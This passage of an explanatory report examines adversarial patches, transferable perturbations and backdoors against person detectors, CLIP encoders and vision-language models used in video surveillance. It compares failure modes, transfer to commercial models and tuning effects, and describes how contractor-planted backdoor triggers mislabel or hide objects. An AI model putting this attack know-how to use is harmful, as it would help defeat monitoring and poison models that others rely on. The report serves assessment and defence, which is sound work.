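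Never omitting a box doesn't show that a model detects people reliably, since a program that ignored the image and always returned a box around its centre would have no omissions either. Every photograph in the test contained a person, so the results don't show how often these models would draw a box when no one is there. That rate is just as important for a surveillance camera, which may film an empty corridor for most of the night.

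### When a wrong box is worse than none

Liang and colleagues regard omission as the least dangerous failure because software can notice an empty answer, while a misplaced box looks like a correct one. Their argument fits a robot or vehicle that has asked for the location of a particular person and is about to act on the reply. It fits surveillance less well, because "no person" is the normal answer when a camera watches a yard. Software can't recognize that answer as a fault without other evidence that somebody is there, such as a triggered motion sensor or a track that suddenly ends.

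Whether a misplaced box does more harm than a missing one depends on how the system uses the box. If the system sends an alert whenever anyone enters a site, a misplaced box does less harm, because a "person" box in the wrong place still triggers the alert and a guard who looks at the whole picture will see the intruder.

The opposite holds when the system uses the box to cut out a crop. After a substitution, the crop shows mostly the patch. The system stores an embedding of this meaningless pattern under the correct time and camera, so a search for "person with a red backpack" has nothing to match. The index still contains an entry for the visit, so a check that every detected person has a crop will pass. A box that fits only the patch is also smaller than the person, so software that estimates distance from box height will overestimate the wearer's distance. Rules that detect when someone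 crosses a line or enters a zone may fail for the same reason.

Displacement covers a wide range of errors, and some of them are mild. If a box has the right size but slides sideways by a third of its width, the overlap measure drops to 0.5:

(1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

A box just beyond that point counts as displaced although it still contains almost two thirds of the correct area. Such a crop might cut off a backpack, but it would hardly hide the person. The published percentages don't separate these boxes from ones that miss the person entirely, such as a box around a lamp post on the far side of the picture.

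Liang and colleagues also raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, which allows a sideways shift of only about a twentieth of the box's width. Qwen3-VL's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, though it still never omitted a box. InternVL3's rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%, because a missing box fails at any threshold. The patch had made nearly all of Qwen3-VL's boxes imprecise, but most were still good enough for a rough crop. Such boxes are adequate for a site that only needs to know whether someone is present, but not for one that measures positions.

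### The same patch with a different request

Operators can phrase a request in many ways, and a generative model's answer depends on the phrasing. Liang and colleagues computed each pattern for one wording of a request, then tested the same pattern with three other wordings.

| Model | Failures with the original request | Failures with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 28.0% to 45.9% |
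| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 39.2% to 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 17.1% to 17.9% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 1.3% to 2.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 19.7% to 42.7% |

For PaliGemma 2, changing "people" to "persons" lowered the failure rate from 55.2% to 39.2%. MiniCPM-V had looked like the most robust of all eleven models, but one ordinary rewording raised its failure rate to 42.7%, with a pattern that had not been computed for that wording. When the generative models are ranked by their worst result instead of their first, LFM2.5-VL is the best and MiniCPM-V drops to third.

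Rewording the request is therefore an unreliable defence, because it can help the attacker as easily as the operator. An attacker could also compute a pattern against several wordings at once, which this test did not cover. A vendor's result for one fixed request is weak evidence of how a product performs when users type their own, so testers should try the same patch with at least a handful of phrasings.

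Changing the wording affected the rate of failure more than the kind. With every wording, InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 mostly failed by omitting the box, and Qwen3-VL never omitted one. MiniCPM-V's original request told it to output only a box. With the other three wordings, which lacked that restriction, it returned no valid box in 7% to 9% of cases, so the instruction explains part of what looks like a property of the model.

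### Street scenes

Liang and colleagues also tested the patterns on 999 daytime street scenes recorded from moving vehicles, taken from a collection they had not used to compute the patterns. All eleven models found fewer people in these scenes even without a patch, and the patches' effect was stronger in some cases and weaker in others.

| Model | People found without a patch | All failures, photographs | All failures, street | No box, photographs | No box, street |
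|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 74.5% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| YOLO26s | 75.5% | 65.3% | 38.7% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 89.8% | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.4% | 8.8% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 90.7% | 54.9% | 40.2% | 29.9% | 1.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | 27.6% | 57.7% | 35.4% | 56.7% | 4.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 86.7% | 55.2% | 15.4% | 53.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3% | 20.1% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

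The first column of percentages refers to the street scenes. RT-DETRv2's failure rate rose to 80.4% and YOLO-World's to 25.3%. LFM2.5-VL's fell to 5.8%, the lowest of all, while MiniCPM-V's stayed close to 9%.

The kind of failure changed most in the two Grounding DINO models and in InternVL3. Grounding DINO Tiny failed about as often as before, but in the street it mostly returned a wrong box. The box fitted the patch in 16.6% of cases and neither the patch nor the person in 36.7%. InternVL3's displacements rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. The three fixed-class detectors and YOLO-World still failed mostly by omission. A team could therefore conclude from tests on stock photographs that a model's failures leave a gap in the log, then find a different pattern of failure at its own site.

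The study doesn't establish why this happened. One possible reason is that some boxes barely pass the overlap test with the grey patch, so a small shift makes them fail. This explanation would fit InternVL3, which already struggled with these scenes, better than Grounding DINO, which found about 90% of the pedestrians without a patch.

InternVL3's results also show how an attack success rate can mislead when a model often misses people without an attack. The model found only about 276 of the 999 pedestrians with no patch and, unexpectedly, slightly more, 305, with a plain grey patch. With the adversarial pattern, it missed 108 of those 305, a success rate of 35.4%. The rate excludes the other 694 pedestrians because the model had already missed them with the grey patch. Anyone comparing products should therefore read the attack success rate alongside the share of people each product finds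 with a blank patch in view.

Street scenes resemble surveillance footage more than stock photographs do, but a vehicle's camera films pedestrians from roughly their own height, while a rooftop camera films them from above and often from farther away. Blur and compression would also remove some of a pattern's fine detail, which would probably weaken the attack. Liang and colleagues removed night scenes and pictures with several people, so their results don't cover a dark car park or a crowd. Their rates also apply to single images, not to a person's whole visit.

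### Altered logos in visible light and infrared

Some sites pair an ordinary camera with an infrared one, partly in the hope that an attack that fools one will fail on the other. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, tested whether a single altered logo could mislead CLIP-style encoders on both kinds of image. They kept the outline of an existing logo and changed its interior, so that people would still see it as a logo. The attack counted as successful only if the encoder gave both images the same wrong label, which the attacker had picked in advance.

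This attack differs from hiding a person from a detector because the encoder chose from a list of 30 or 31 labels for the whole image. In two of the four image collections, the correct label was always "person". In a surveillance system, such an attack would affect the search or labelling stage, after the first-stage detector had found someone.

On OpenAI's CLIP, the attack succeeded on both images for 29% of the pairs from COCO, 45% from RGBDT500, 71% from LasHeR and 90% from CrowdHuman. A random patch never produced the chosen label on both images, so covering part of the picture can't explain the result. The best of three earlier patch methods reached at most 10%.

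However, the attack would be hard to carry out at a real site. Zhang and colleagues fitted a new design to each pair of images, and they needed the encoder's score for every label each time they tried a variation. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, call this a score-based black-box attack. A person about to walk past a camera has neither those scores nor the image the camera will record. A garment with one fixed logo would have to work in every frame, which the study didn't test.

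All the images were digital, and software estimated how each logo would look in infrared. Filling the infrared logo with uniform grey instead reduced success on both images from 71% to 42% in a mixed sample. A thermal camera records heat rather than ink, so a printed logo might well look closer to the grey version.

The logo's shape also accounted for much of the attack's success. Without the computed pattern inside the outline, the attack still succeeded on 50% of the pairs in the same sample. In the published examples, the attacker's label is something the logo depicts, such as an animal. An encoder that answers "bear" for a person with a large picture of a bear on their chest is wrong, but the label does match part of the image. Ordinary printed clothing could cause some of the same errors, much as slogans do.

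Zhang and colleagues then gave the altered images to six generative models without adapting the logos to them. On average, 30% of captions for visible images and 41% for infrared images described the attacker's chosen object as a real part of the scene. The logos had much less effect on answers to general questions about the images, where accuracy fell by about 2 to 7 percentage points. Part of the damage to captions came from covering some of the picture. InstructBLIP, for example, lost 14.6 points of caption quality on visible images with the altered logo and 11.7 with a random patch. Methods that detect and remove the logo helped only partly, and the attack still worked on 22% of pairs with the best of them.

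### Whether understanding language protects a detector

A model that can relate people to thousands of words for their clothing and actions might plausibly be harder to fool than one with a single "person" class, but NIST's taxonomy treats the question as open. It mentions papers in which models that combine several kinds of data resisted attacks somewhat better, and others in which attackers defeated such models on every kind of input at once.

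The comparison by Liang and colleagues gives only weak support to the idea that richer language ability protects a model, because failure rates vary widely within each group. The simple average of the failure rates on photographs is 68.5% for the fixed-class detectors, 45.6% for the open-vocabulary ones and 31.3% for the generative models, which have by far the richest language. But YOLO-World and Grounding DINO Tiny both match regions with free text, yet one failed on 18.2% of the images and the other on 63.6%. Among the generative models, the two with a box marker average 56.5% and the three without one average 14.5%. All five can answer questions in sentences, so the ability to use language can't account for that gap, but the difference in output format offers a possible mechanism.

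The groups also differ in size, training data and image resolution, any of which could affect the averages. A cleaner test would keep the image encoder and output format the same and change only the language part. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy et al., 2026) came closer to that design, although it studied blur, pixelation and similar noise instead of patches. It found that open-vocabulary detectors with similar vision backbones lost similar shares of their accuracy, with 3 exceptions among 23, even when the rest of their design differed.

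Pathak and colleagues also compared three versions of one detector, FIBER, trained on descriptions ranging from short phrases to elaborate sentences. Under pixelation, the three kept 70%, 68% and 69% of their normal accuracy. Rewriting the captions at test time to mention that the picture was low-resolution also made hardly any difference. Neither change in language made up for the detail lost from the image. A patch damages the image features in a different way, but this result gives no reason to expect that language would repair them.

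Resistance to noise does not predict resistance to patches. In Pathak and colleagues' tests, a large version of YOLO-World kept only 22% of its accuracy under pixelation, while a small detector from the Grounding DINO family kept 58%. Yet YOLO-World was the strongest of the six detectors against patches at the usual thresholds. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review that tested 15 types of image corruption, credits Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector, with "remarkable robustness". That finding does not establish resistance to patches, because every pixel of a patch is chosen to defeat the model, unlike fog or random noise.

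The best evidence that language can improve robustness comes from training. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) used adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately disturbed images, on CLIP's image encoder. Some earlier versions of the method disturbed each image to push it away from its class name, such as "dog". Theirs used a detailed caption instead, so the encoder had to learn to preserve more of the image than its main object. Theirs was the most robust of the methods they compared on 12 of 16 image collections that the encoder had not trained on. Captions that described an object's properties helped more than captions that only named objects.

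Here the text guides training to improve the image encoder, so an operator gains nothing from typing a longer query. Waseda and colleagues also tested classification under perturbations too faint to see, while a patch can change its part of the image as much as the printer allows. Their result suggests that captions could help make an encoder more robust, but it doesn't show that a detector using such an encoder would still detect a person wearing a patch.

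## Whether products inherit the weaknesses of public models

The tests of eleven person-finding models used a separate pattern for each one. The fear about surveillance is that an attacker could skip that work, because one pattern would do for products from several vendors. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Vendors build on the same few public models.
2. An attack made on a public model also works on the models that vendors derive from it.
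3. It also works on models of a different origin.
4. It survives printing, distance, changing light, compression and cropping.
5. The model it fools is the one that decides whether anyone gets an alert.

If all five conditions hold, one object could evade several vendors' products, but the conditions aren't all equally necessary. The attack wouldn't need to work on unrelated models if every vendor had adapted the same public one, and it would hardly matter which model each vendor had started from if attacks transferred easily between unrelated models. In either case, the attack must still work when recorded by a real camera and reach the model that raises the alert.

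The first two premises are about inheritance. Evidence for the first comes mostly from what vendors choose to disclose, and evidence for the second from laboratory tests.

### What vendors disclose

Axis and Verkada both say their searches use open-source models. Axis says it took a foundation model with more than 2.5 billion parameters, trained on billions of image-text pairs, and tuned it on its own surveillance material. Verkada says it uses an open-source version of CLIP, but does not say which one or mention any tuning. Intel's reference kit for shops uses a public CLIP model by default, but whoever installs it can choose another, and search stays off until somebody enables it. The default therefore reflects what is convenient for developers and may differ from what any particular shop runs.

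Public models also appear in two smaller examples. Network Optix's *Reconfigurable, Prompt-Based Video Detection at the Edge with OpenAI's CLIP and Nx* (2025) describes live alerts and archive searches based on OpenAI's CLIP. The company, which makes video software, planned to open these features to developers later that year. *Semantic Search*, a documentation page for the open-source video recorder Frigate, describes a choice between CLIP models from the company Jina and embeddings from a provider the user selects.

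A generative model can pass through several companies before it reaches a product. Milestone Systems' *Hafnia Specialized VLMs* (2025) explains how Milestone tuned NVIDIA's open Cosmos Reason model on about 150,000 hours of video, half from the US and half from Europe. According to Milestone Systems' *From frontier model to trusted real world video intelligence* (2026), its tuned Cosmos models now generate the video summaries in its own software, and other companies can build the models into theirs.

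Cosmos Reason is also built on another company's model. NVIDIA's model card *cosmos-reason1-7b* lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, as the starting point, and NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 32B* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL-32B for a later version. Milestone doesn't specify which version it tuned. A customer of a company that buys Milestone's service could be three steps removed from a Qwen model without having seen the name.

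### What they leave out

These disclosures show that several products use public models, but not that they use the same one. "CLIP" is the name of OpenAI's original models, but people also use it for encoders that others trained by the same method on different data. Two vendors could therefore both truthfully say they use CLIP without sharing any weights. The SCAM tests with handwritten notes showed that encoders trained this way can differ a lot.

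Other vendors disclose less. i-PRO (2025) announced a free-text search "powered by generative AI", a description that would fit dozens of models.

There seems to be no public survey of which models surveillance vendors use. In a trade survey by asmag.com, *2025 Video Surveillance Tech Survey*, natural-language search scored 3.92 out of 5 for suitability and 3.2 for technical maturity, but the survey reported nothing about the underlying models.

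A useful survey would count products by their exact weights, ideally in proportion to the number of cameras. Suppose four public models had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. The chance that two products picked at random shared a model would be

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

An attack that spread only through inherited weaknesses would reach at most 40% of the market, even if it worked on every product derived from the most popular model. The real market shares could be far more or less concentrated than this.

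Suppliers of developer kits could push the market towards a few models. NVIDIA's blueprint for video search and summarisation offers two image encoders, SigLIP2 and C-RADIO, along with detectors such as Grounding DINO and RT-DETR and a choice of generative models. The range is small, but customers who choose different models from it will have systems with different weaknesses.

A vendor has a reason to keep the encoder it has chosen. Frigate warns that embeddings from different models are incompatible, so a user who switches has to index the footage again. At the 800 million embeddings a day that Verkada reports, a 30-day archive would hold about 24 billion. A vendor could use the new encoder only for new recordings and keep the old index until its footage expires, but it would have to run both encoders until then. An attack on a popular encoder could therefore keep working long after researchers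 had published it.

### The private parts of a product

Most products also contain parts that an attacker can't download. Axis and Verkada use software in their cameras to find moving objects before the public model receives anything, and neither company says what that software is based on. There is no particular reason to expect an attack designed for a CLIP-style encoder to work on this first-stage detector. If the detector still finds the person, the system stores a cropped image with the time and place, even if the image's embedding is useless.

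An investigator may also be able to find the person without the encoder. Axis keeps its older filters for clothing colour and object type, which use data from the camera. i-PRO says its cameras generate 98 predefined attributes. If a search for "person with red backpack" returns nothing, the investigator could still filter for people in the yard between two and three o'clock.

A shared encoder therefore supports a narrower concern than the argument's conclusion. One object might spoil text searches in several products, but hiding the person carrying it would also require an attack on the products' detectors. The difference is smaller for a product that sends whole frames to a public model, because the attack doesn't also have to fool a private detector.

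Tuning also weakens the first premise, because a tuned model is no longer the public one. How much this protects a product depends on the second premise, that attacks survive tuning.

### The first direct test on CLIP

In the University of Oxford study *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024), Hu, Gu and colleagues used two of CLIP's public image encoders to test whether models derived from CLIP inherit its weaknesses. For each photograph, they computed a faint perturbation that turned the encoder's internal representation of every part of the picture away from its normal direction. They then gave the altered photographs to more than 20 models that other researchers had derived from CLIP. They had computed the perturbations without inspecting those models or sending them trial images.

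Between them, the models labelled every pixel with a class, drew boxes around objects, wrote captions and answered questions. The usual score for pixel labelling is the average overlap between the predicted and correct areas of each class. This score fell from 54.1 to 6.1 for SAN, one of the labelling models.

Scores for different tasks aren't comparable, so the table shows how much of its normal score each model kept under attack. The two attacks came from CLIP-trained models, one a small vision transformer and the other a ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional design.

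| Derived model and task | Kept after attack from the transformer | Kept after attack from the ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| SAN, smaller version, pixel labels | 11% | 57% |
| SAN, larger version, pixel labels | 25% | 45% |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt version, pixel labels | 44% | 2% |
| Detic, boxes for familiar classes | 39% | 30% |
| Detic, boxes for new classes | 19% | 14% |
| LLaVA, captions | 53% | 79% |
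| LLaVA, answers to questions | 70% | 93% |

The attacks did the most damage when the attacker's model closely matched the target. The smaller SAN uses the same transformer design as the first attack, and it keeps CLIP's weights frozen while training a small network beside them. An attacker who has the public encoder therefore has most of SAN. When the attack came from the ConvNeXt instead, SAN kept more than half of its score. But ZegFormer and ZSSeg-Baseline, two other labelling models built on the transformer, did slightly worse against the ConvNeXt attack than against the transformer one.

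The damage depended heavily on the particular pattern of pixel changes. Hu and colleagues adapted two earlier attack methods to the same encoder, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change, and SAN's score fell only to 49.1 with one and 34.3 with the other.

An attack built using SAN, a complete derived model, lowered the score of DeOP, another labelling model, from 48.7 to 37.2, while an attack built using the shared CLIP encoder lowered it to 5.7. An attacker may therefore gain more from downloading the free encoder than from obtaining a copy of a competitor's finished product.

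Hu and colleagues also repeated the attack using encoders of the same design trained for ordinary classification instead of matching images with text. Those attacks carried over much less well. The derived models therefore seem to inherit a weakness specific to CLIP's training, and two products don't become equally vulnerable just because both use a vision transformer.

The attacks lowered scores most on classes the detectors had not been trained on. Under the most effective attack, the six detectors kept an average of 29% of their normal score on familiar classes and 14% on new ones. Hu and colleagues expected this, since a detector has to rely on CLIP's original knowledge to recognise a new class. By the same logic, tuning on surveillance footage might protect a query such as "person" better than "person carrying a cello", although nobody seems to have tested this.

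The models held up best on question answering, where they kept 67% of their accuracy on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models often guess from the wording of the question. If so, part of the apparent robustness comes from relying too little on the image, which is undesirable in a surveillance product.

The study applied a separate perturbation to each image file, which a person in front of a camera can't do. The derived models were research models working on everyday photographs. The study is good evidence that weaknesses pass from CLIP to models derived from it, but it provides little evidence about whether a physical object could exploit them.

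### Why tuning leaves so much in place

A vendor can adapt an encoder by training a new final layer, adding small trainable parts, or adjusting all the weights. If it only trains a new final layer, the encoder is unchanged and responds to an attack exactly as before. Even when the vendor adjusts all the weights, it usually starts from weights learned from an enormous amount of data and changes them only as much as its own, much smaller dataset requires.

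A single layer shows what follows. Suppose its original weights are W, tuning adds a change D, and p is the disturbance that reaches the layer. The response to the disturbance is then

(W + D)p = Wp + Dp

If the original response Wp has length 10 and tuning changes it by at most 2, its length stays at least 8. A change of 7 could reduce it to 3. A real encoder has many layers that don't behave this simply, but the example shows why an attack tends to keep working after light tuning and may not after heavy tuning.

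Ordinary tuning also does not reward removing the weakness. The training images contain no attacks, so a model that is easy to fool gets the same score as one that is not. Developers of search products have another reason to stay close to the public model, because the image embeddings must still match the text embeddings of any phrase a user might type. Heavy tuning on people and vehicles could improve searches for them but worsen searches for everything else.

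Accuracy gains from tuning are a poor measure of how much the encoder has changed. Milestone Systems reports that tuning improved its model's understanding of traffic direction by 19.4% and its verification of alerts by 4.4%, but such gains can come with either large or small changes to the part of the model that an attack exploits. Determining whether the tuned model inherits the original's weaknesses requires developing an attack on the original and trying it on the tuned model.

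### 352 models from 21 backbones

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of the effect of tuning. The researchers trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, the pretrained networks on which others build their own models. For some classifiers they kept the backbone fixed and trained only the last layers, and for others they adjusted every weight. They then tested about 20,000 pairs of models, making an attack on one model and trying it on another built from the same backbone.

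The backbones were trained only on images, through tasks such as restoring colours or solving jigsaw puzzles, and several used designs that are now old. None was a CLIP model, so the study tests the general principle of inheritance but provides no direct evidence about encoders trained with text.

Attack success depended most on whether training had changed all of the target's weights. Attacks made on a sibling model came close to white-box success when training had changed only the target's last layers, but were substantially weaker when it had changed all the weights. They were also weaker on images of pets and flowers than on more general collections. Surveillance crops are also a specialised kind of image, but the study gives no explanation that would allow a prediction for them.

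An attack made on the untuned backbone worked better than almost all attacks made on other models tuned from it, and it remained highly effective however the target had been tuned. This agrees with the Oxford result that the shared backbone is a better surrogate than another model tuned from it. In a separate test with one backbone, Arakelyan and colleagues gave the attacker either the backbone's weights alone or every detail of the target's training except its weights. On average, the backbone's weights were at least as useful to the attacker. Keeping the tuning data secret may therefore protect a product less than its vendor expects.

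The study's results look stronger than they are for two reasons. Its success rate counts every wrong answer, including those on images the model would have got wrong without the attack. The study also reports that the backbone attack beat a strong black-box method, but that method could send the target only ten trial images per attack. According to the paper's own review, such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. The comparison doesn't matter much for surveillance, because a passer-by can't send even ten, but it gives no reason to think the backbone attack would beat a well-resourced black-box attack.

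### Evidence since then

Attacks can do more damage when the attacker has the target's exact encoder. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked only the CLIP encoder used by several generative models, not their language models, and reports losses of 94.5% in captioning and 75.7% in question answering. In the Oxford study, LLaVA lost only about half of its captioning score to an attack built on a different CLIP encoder, even though the perturbations allowed were stronger. The methods also differ, but the contrast suggests that knowing the exact encoder helps the attacker a lot.

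Mei and colleagues also give a reason why damage to the encoder should reach the language model. If the layer connecting the two is linear, then

change at the language model ≥ σ × change at the encoder's output

where σ is the smallest factor by which the layer can shrink a change. With σ at 0.3, a change of 10 in the encoder's output becomes a change of at least 3. The guarantee disappears if σ is zero, and even a large change in the language model's input needn't alter its answer.

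A product's vulnerability also depends on which part of the encoder's output it uses. Generative models mostly use the embeddings of the separate image tiles, while a search usually compares one embedding for the whole crop. Mei and colleagues estimate that an attack aimed at the whole-image embedding passes less than a fifth as much disturbance to the language model as one aimed at the tile embeddings. The same attack could therefore affect two products to different degrees even if their encoders have identical weights.

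Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, used a different attack on CLIP and other vision transformers and found that downstream tasks inherited the models' weakness. The attack disrupted classification, captioning, segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval between images and text. Retrieval is the closest of these tasks to a surveillance search.

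The evidence against inheritance concerns products that differ more from the public model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that most attacks of this kind assume the target's encoder is the same as the surrogate's or very similar, and found that they transferred poorly when it wasn't. For an attack to work, they explain, it must first disturb the target's encoder, and the disturbance must then change what the rest of the model does.

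To examine the second hurdle, they marked the 20% of image tiles that mattered most to a CLIP encoder and the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder of the same type. The intersection over union of the two sets was 0.112. Two random selections of that size would give about 0.04/0.36, or 0.111, so the tiles that mattered most to the encoder did not help predict which mattered most to LLaVA. Such maps only roughly indicate what a model uses, and the results of Mei and colleagues show that an attack can succeed despite this mismatch when the encoder is the same. Still, the mismatch helps explain why a successful attack on an encoder can have little effect on a complete product.

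According to *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu et al., 2025), it is "open and underexplored" whether versions of CLIP tuned for tasks such as pixel labelling inherit its weaknesses. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) presents a defence against attackers who use a public encoder to fool any model tuned from it. Its threat model assumes the attack still works after tuning, so the paper isn't independent proof that it does.

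No published study seems to have built an attack on a public encoder and compared its success, on crops from real cameras, before and after a vendor tuned the encoder for surveillance. A vendor could run this test fairly easily because it knows which encoder it started from. If the attack fools the original on 90% of crops and the tuned version on 85%, the tuning has given almost no protection. If it fools the tuned version on only 20%, the product is much less vulnerable than the original, at least to that attack. A buyer can ask for both figures without asking which encoder the vendor used.

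### Weaknesses that somebody planted

The weaknesses described so far are unintended. A public model can be easy to fool even if nobody has tampered with it, and everyone who downloads it gets the same flaw. To create a backdoor, someone deliberately interferes with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the image.

*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) is the first study of this threat in open-vocabulary detectors. In its scenario, a company has a few hundred labelled images and pays an outside contractor to adapt Grounding DINO to them. The contractor leaves the public weights unchanged and adds a small set of trained values to the model's image and text sides. These values improve detection on the company's images but also make the model respond to the backdoor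 trigger.

The company would have little reason to suspect anything, because the compromised detector does detect objects better. On a dataset of drone images, its average precision on clean pictures rose from 15.1 to 46.0. When the trigger was present, it gave 83% of the marked objects the label the attacker had chosen. Across six datasets, one of them thermal images, this rate ranged from 75% to 100%, and was similarly high for GLIP. An acceptance test that measured only ordinary accuracy would have approved all of these detectors.

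Raj and Arora also trained detectors to overlook marked objects. Their success rate was close to 100% on almost every collection, but so was that of a simpler method whose trigger had no effect on precision. They acknowledge that this makes the rate nearly meaningless. The change in precision when the trigger is added is more informative. Precision fell by more than half on five of the six collections, including a drop from 83.5 to 6.8 on vehicles, but only from 39.8 to 35.2 on the drone images.

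Unlike a flaw in the public model, a backdoor added by a contractor exists only in that contractor's copies, so an attack that relies on it fails against everyone else who uses Grounding DINO. Several vendors could still share the backdoor if they bought the same adapted model. Raj and Arora also cite earlier work in which attackers planted backdoors in CLIP itself, and products tuned from such a copy might inherit the backdoor. A company can remove a contractor's backdoor by returning to the original public model and repeating the adaptation itself, but this won't remove a flaw that the original already had.

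Finding a backdoor in a finished model is harder. Raj and Arora tried blanking out random parts of the image, but by the time this had cut the attack's success from 79% to 63%, ordinary accuracy had fallen by about a third. A method for finding and masking adversarial patches often covered part of the real object instead, and the attack's success rose from 48% to 50%. Changing the class name from "bus" to "buses" left the attack's success at 71%, while changing it to "a bus" cut it to 4%. Raj and Arora think an attacker could overcome this by training on several wordings. Until somebody does, running the same footage with a few versions of each class name is a simple way to check a detector that someone else adapted.

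## Whether one attack works across different vendors

An inherited weakness can expose only the products built on the same public model. To work across the market, an attack must also transfer to models of different origin, remain effective when filmed by a real camera, and fool the model that raises the alert.

### Three ways an attack can carry over

An attack can carry over because two products share the weights of a public encoder, though heavy tuning can weaken the effect.

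Models can also resemble each other because of similar training. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point, so no two had the same weights. Patterns computed on some of the classifiers fooled the others about as often as they fooled the ones they were computed on, or slightly less often. Networks that learn from similar data probably rely on similar features, so a pattern that disturbs those features can work on a model the attacker has never seen.

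Misleading words can work across vendors because nearly all these models can read text. An encoder that can read "taxi" responds to a note with that word on it, whoever trained the encoder. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate model, software or knowledge of the vendor. Switching to an unrelated encoder removes a weakness that lies in shared weights, but the new encoder will almost certainly read text too, and customers who search for lettering on vans want that ability.

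Models that can read text are not all equally easy to fool with it. In the SCAM tests, handwritten notes lowered the accuracy of encoders from several vendors, but by very different amounts. Attacks that use written instructions also depend on the model following them, and models vary in how readily they do.

### One perturbation and nine unfamiliar encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested whether an attack developed on some encoders also works on others with similar training. They computed a single adversarial perturbation on a pool of public CLIP-style encoders and added it, unchanged, to every photograph in eight collections. They gave the altered photographs to nine encoders outside the pool, five from OpenAI and four from other makers. The table shows the attack's average success across the nine. The last column covers a separate test in which the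 encoders had to find the photograph that matched a caption.

| Encoders in the pool | Labelling photographs | Finding photographs by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 65.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first 16 encoders. Doubling the pool from 32 to 64 added two points in labelling and almost nothing in search.

"Success" here means the relative loss of performance:

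success = (score without the attack − score with it) / score without the attack

Attack success here is the relative drop in an encoder's accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%, and so does a fall from 40% to 10%. The study measured wrong labels and wrong search results and did not test a detector, so the 75.6% doesn't mean that the attack hid three out of four people.

Success also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, the largest pool gave a success of 87.6%. This is close to the 89% relative loss in accuracy of an encoder that falls from 90% to guessing among ten labels. On STL-10, which has almost the same classes but larger images, success was 57.1%. Small, blurry surveillance crops might be as vulnerable as the CIFAR-10 images if an attacker could alter their pixels.

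For four of the nine encoders, the largest pool contained models trained by the same method on the same data but at a different size. The averages don't show how much this helped. The other five, all OpenAI's, are a stricter test because the pool contained nothing trained on OpenAI's data.

The search figures also need careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues altered every photograph in the collection. An intruder could alter at most the crops that show them, and the results may differ when one altered crop is among a million clean ones.

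The perturbations seem to exploit what encoders learned from their training data, which may be why they also work on other encoders trained on similar data. Many looked like buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering, and those computed using encoders trained on satellite images looked like satellite images. Changing the photographs used to compute a perturbation made little difference.

Generative models lost less on the whole, and the losses were erratic. These are the results with the largest pool:

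| Model | Captions, COCO | Captions, Flickr30k | Questions, OK-VQA | Questions, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53% | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| LLaVA | 30% | 25% | 32% | 40% |
| BLIP-2 | 64% | 53% | 54% | 67% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29% | 26% | 18% | 4% |

Knowing a product's encoder is evidently not enough to predict how an attack will affect it. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same OpenAI encoder, but one model's score on COCO captions fell almost twice as much as the other's. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 also share an encoder, but on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, BLIP-2's score fell 67% and MiniGPT-4's fell 4%. Resizing the perturbation for MiniGPT-4 could have weakened it, but Huang and colleagues also resized it for BLIP-2, which lost the most.

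### Attacks that reach commercial models

More recent attacks carry over to commercial models whose weights are secret. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) gave each photograph its own perturbation, meant to make a model describe a different picture of their choice. They computed the perturbations on eight open encoders and used an open generative model to find the parts of each photograph that most affected its description. They sent nothing to the commercial models before the final test. In that test of 100 images, the attack succeeded on 93% with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

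The result for Claude matters most because the two strongest earlier methods had about the same success as the new one on GPT-5 and Gemini, but reached only 9% and 20% on Claude. Testing with only those methods would have made Claude look robust. A low transfer rate can reflect the limits of the attack as much as the strength of the model, and a vendor's old test result may not hold for newer attacks.

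However, the study counted an attack as successful even if the model's description of the altered photograph was only moderately similar to its description of the target picture. GPT-5 often described something related to the target rather than the target itself. Its descriptions matched at least one of three target keywords for 88% of the images, but all three for only 19%.

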